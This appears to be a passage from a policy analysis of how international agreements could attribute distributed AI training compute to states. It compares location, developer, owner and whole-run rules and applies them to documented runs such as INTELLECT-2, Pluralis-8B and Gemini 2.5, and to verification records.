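3 × 10²⁶ ÷ 4 = 0.75 × 10²⁶

Each state has a yearly limit of 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A company from A owns the chips in A, B and C, and a local company owns those in D. The table shows how much compute each rule assigns to each state, in units of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Sum | In breach |
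|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3 | none |
| Developer | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | A |
| Owner | 2.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 3 | A |
| Whole run | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 | all four |

Under the location rule, no state breaks its limit, although the run is three times as large as any of them could host alone. The limit still prevents the four states from repeating the run together that year, because each has only 0.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP left.

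The location rule works reasonably well if states want to keep their computing efforts in balance, but it fails if they want to prevent anyone from training a model with more than a certain amount of compute. The developer still ends up with a model trained on 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and can copy the weights to any of the four countries. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run would catch this run however the states divided it, provided they shared their figures.

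The developer rule gives the simplest result and counts no part of the run twice. But A's inspectors could visit only a quarter of the chips without other governments' consent, and B, C and D would have little reason to report a run that was not assigned to them.

The owner rule has a similar weakness, and it also requires deciding who counts as an owner. One company may own the chips, another may operate the building and a third may rent the computing time. Richardson and colleagues found that American companies operated 18% of 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, and that these projects made up 48% of the total investment value. If the operators also owned the chips, the location and owner rules would give different states for about half of this capacity. The estimate is rough because the data end in 2024, investment value is used as a proxy for computing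 power, and projects with 36% of the value had no identifiable operator.

The whole-run rule counts a total of 12 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a run of 3 × 10²⁶. A state that hosted 1% of the chips would be assigned as much compute as one that hosted half. That gives every host a strong reason to find out how large a run is before allowing it, but it could also discourage small states from hosting chips for legitimate international projects.

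Either rule can also miss compute when a state has not joined the agreement. If D had not joined, the location rule would assign only 2.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, and D's quarter of the run would count against nobody's limit. The developer rule would still assign the whole run to A. If the developer came from D instead, the developer rule would assign none of the run to any member state.

The rules can assign even a run at one site to different states. If OpenAI trained a model entirely at Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 owns, the location and ownership rules would assign the run to the United Arab Emirates, while the developer rule would assign it to the United States.

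### The rules applied to four documented runs

The next table sets out whom each rule would charge and which facts are missing.

| Run | Location | Developer | Owner | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | sites unpublished, probably United States | United States | United States | United States and any other host |
| INTELLECT-1 | five unnamed countries, shares unknown | United States | states of the cloud companies, unpublished | each of the five, in full |
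| INTELLECT-2 | cluster and writers both unknown | United States | unknown | depends on whether rollouts count |
| Pluralis-8B | countries and shares unknown | Pluralis's home state | Pluralis's state and many others | every state with a contributor, in full |

The rules probably all assign Gemini 2.5 to the United States. Google is American and owns its chips, and its largest known TPU sites are in the United States. If one of the data centers was in Europe, the location rule would assign part of the run to a European state, and the whole-run rule would assign the full run to both that state and the United States. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so an agreement using the developer rule would have to specify whether the parent company or the subsidiary determines the home state.

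For Gemini 2.5, the unknown total compute matters more than the unknown data center locations. Epoch AI assumes a range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The low figure would be half of the example's American limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the high figure would be five times the limit.

The developer rule assigns all 6 × 10²² FLOP of INTELLECT-1's training to the United States, where its developer, Prime Intellect, is based, while the location rule divides them among five countries. Equal shares would be 1.2 × 10²² FLOP each, but the real shares could have been very unequal because nodes joined and left throughout the run.

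The owner rule is hardest to apply here. Many contributors rented servers from cloud companies, so the contributor, the company that owned the chips and the chips themselves could be in three different countries. A fifth rule would assign the computation to the contributor's state. This fits the idea that whoever pays for computation is responsible for it, but it requires knowing the home countries of 30 contributors, many of whom are identified only by screen names.

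For INTELLECT-2, the states would first have to decide whether generating rollouts, the model's written answers, counts as training. At the upper limit calculated earlier, the central cluster used about 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP and the machines that generated the rollouts used about 3.4 × 10²². The run falls below the draft's Monitored Threshold of 10²² FLOP if only the cluster counts, but the combined total of about 4 × 10²² would require approval.

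There is a good argument for including rollouts, because the trainers cannot update the model without them and leaving them out would ignore about 80% of the compute in this run. Scher and colleagues include reinforcement learning and self-play in their definition of training, which suggests that they would count rollouts, though they don't mention them specifically.

The argument against is practical, because chips do the same work whether they write an answer for a trainer or for a customer. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could distinguish training from answering questions partly by network speed, because training usually needs much faster links. But network speed wouldn't identify rollouts as training, because they need only slow links.

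A rule that counts rollouts would also need to specify which generated data to include. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 partly on SYNTHETIC-2, a dataset it had generated on scattered machines. If answers written during training count, it is not obvious why answers written a few months earlier should not. An agreement could count everything generated specifically for one model, but inspectors would then need to know what each dataset was for.

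Pluralis-8B is a small run with many possible hosts. Scher and colleagues would count the operations its chips performed, about 3.4 × 10²² FLOP, rather than the 2.6 × 10²² FLOP that the rule of thumb gives.

Pluralis may have supplied about 56% of the network's capacity, so a location rule would probably assign the largest share of the run to wherever its own machines were. Outsiders contributed 330 nodes, each of which did about 0.1% of the work on average. Under the whole-run rule, a country where one person lent a graphics card for three days could be assigned the entire run, nearly a thousand times what that card did. A minimum share, such as 1% of the run, would prevent this but leave many small contributions unassigned.

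### How far frontier runs stay traceable

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that worries about distributed training are overstated. They argue that only about a dozen companies own data centers that could together supply a frontier run. Governments can track these companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of computing time. Smaller sites would also be hard to build secretly, and connecting them would require visible cable construction.

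The example above supports this view for runs of that size. At 30% of peak speed, a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 116,000 H100s for 100 days, or 29,000 in each of four states. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably locate sites of around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect sites below 100 to be quite hard to find.

Low-communication methods weaken the argument about cables most. Google's four-region test in 2026 ran over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, so it needed no new cable construction that could have revealed it. A frontier model would need much more bandwidth, but a large company may already have enough between its sites. But these methods do not reduce the number of chips needed, so chip purchases and electricity use would still be evidence of a run.

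Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to keep their lead, because these companies can adopt any improvement that small groups discover and still have far more chips. They therefore consider export controls on chips as relevant as before. But they warn that low-communication methods make it easier to split a run deliberately to stay under a threshold. They recommend that cloud companies check who their customers are and share information with each other, and they think work on such checks is moving too slowly.

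Reinforcement learning could make training runs even harder to trace, as Transformer also notes, because it needs fewer exchanges between chips. For example, most of INTELLECT-2's compute came from machines that never exchanged data with one another. A frontier run of this kind would still need an enormous number of chips, and the same few companies own most of them.

Chip ownership identifies the developer and the owner, which is enough for two of the four attribution rules. It does not show how a company with campuses in three countries divided a particular run among them. Purchase records would show that Google has chips in a country, and electricity use would show that they were busy, but neither would show which model they were training.

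### Networks with no one to charge

The developer rule applies only if a training run has a developer. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) of Pluralis Research proposes a system without one, in which many participants would train a model together and receive shares in it according to the compute they contribute. Each would hold only part of the weights, and nobody could extract the complete model.

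Long thinks the greatest long-term risk of such a model is that it can't be switched off. A few people can cut the power to a data center, but a model in his network keeps running as long as enough participants stay, and those who earn money from it have a reason to stay. If the network checks contributions only occasionally, outsiders could disrupt a dangerous run in an emergency. If it checks every contribution almost perfectly and with little overhead, physically disrupting the communication lines might be the only option left.

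Even so, he argues that such networks would reduce risk overall. The training data and methods would be public, decisions would need broad agreement, and companies would have less reason to race each other. Smaller states could contribute chips and own part of a leading model without paying for a whole national program.

Shared ownership would offer another way to assign a run to a state, because a network that pays people for compute has to record how much each of them contributed. But Covenant-72B's public records identify contributors only by number, which limits this method. In Long's system, people could also sell their shares, so the owners of a finished model might not be the people who trained it.

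A developer kept control of essential parts of every documented internet run, including Pluralis-8B, so each run had someone who could be charged. The objection that nobody can be held responsible is therefore a prediction about future runs, and its importance depends on how large a network with no such developer could become.

Long expects that networks that pay their participants will gather far more computing power than any company. He notes that Bitcoin mining used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times what 350,000 H100s would draw, the number Meta planned to buy in 2024. Single sites have since passed one gigawatt, which lowers the ratio to about 17. Like Epoch AI's comparison with Bitcoin, the figure shows how much computing power a financial incentive can attract, not how many chips are available for AI.

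Epoch AI doubts that training runs over the internet will reach the frontier this decade, but thinks they limit regulation even if they never do. Rules that rely on finding large data centers can control only models too large to train over the internet.

That floor is close to some of the proposed thresholds. Covenant-72B used about half of the 10²⁴ FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. Limits of 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP are about 200 and 2,000 times what that run used. Agreements with high thresholds can rely on the small number of large companies for some years, but an agreement with a threshold of 10²⁴ would have to deal with open networks from the start. This helps explain why Scher and colleagues want to track clusters as small as 16 H100s and restrict research on distributed training.

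### Proving where a run took place

Each rule needs different facts:

| Fact | Rules that need it | Possible record |
|---|---|---|
| The country of each site | location, whole run | chip registers, cloud companies' records |
| FLOP performed at each site | location, owner | job logs at each site |
| Total FLOP of the run | all | the developer's logs and token counts |
| Proof that the sites trained the same model | all | saved weights, logs of the exchanges |
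| Who owned or rented the chips | owner | purchase and rental contracts |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examines the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and in the US executive order of October 2023, which has since been revoked. It finds that such rules rely on figures that companies report themselves. Regulators have no independent technical way to check these figures or to detect a run that a company divided across reporting boundaries.

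Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, states would update a register of their clusters every 90 days, listing the location, type and number of chips. Before a monitored run, they would hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors could request saved copies of the model during training and rerun some of the declared work to check that it matched. A state that suspected a hidden site could ask for an inspection, but the United States and China would both have to agree.

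Low-communication training could make part of this checking easier. In a synchronous run, each update uses gradients from every site, so an inspector at one site cannot reproduce the work without data from the others. A DiLoCo site trains alone between exchanges, so an inspector with the starting weights and the site's own data could, in principle, repeat one round and compare the result. Small rounding differences between chips would complicate the comparison, and nobody has reported doing this in an international inspection.

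For most documented runs, private records such as Prime Intellect's rental data and Pluralis's log of internet addresses could probably show where the training took place, though internet addresses give only approximate locations. Google presumably knows exactly which data centers it used to train Gemini. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites estimates that an early Gemini run used 12 to 19 pods, or roughly 49,000 to 78,000 chips, in an unknown number of data centers.

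OpenDiLoCo is the only confirmed cross-border run that outsiders can divide by location using published facts. Its four servers had the same number of GPUs and trained for the same number of steps, so the location rule would assign half of the run to the United States, for the servers in Texas and Delaware, and a quarter each to Canada and Finland. The developer rule would assign all of it to the United States. To apply the owner rule, outsiders would still need the names and home countries of the four cloud companies.
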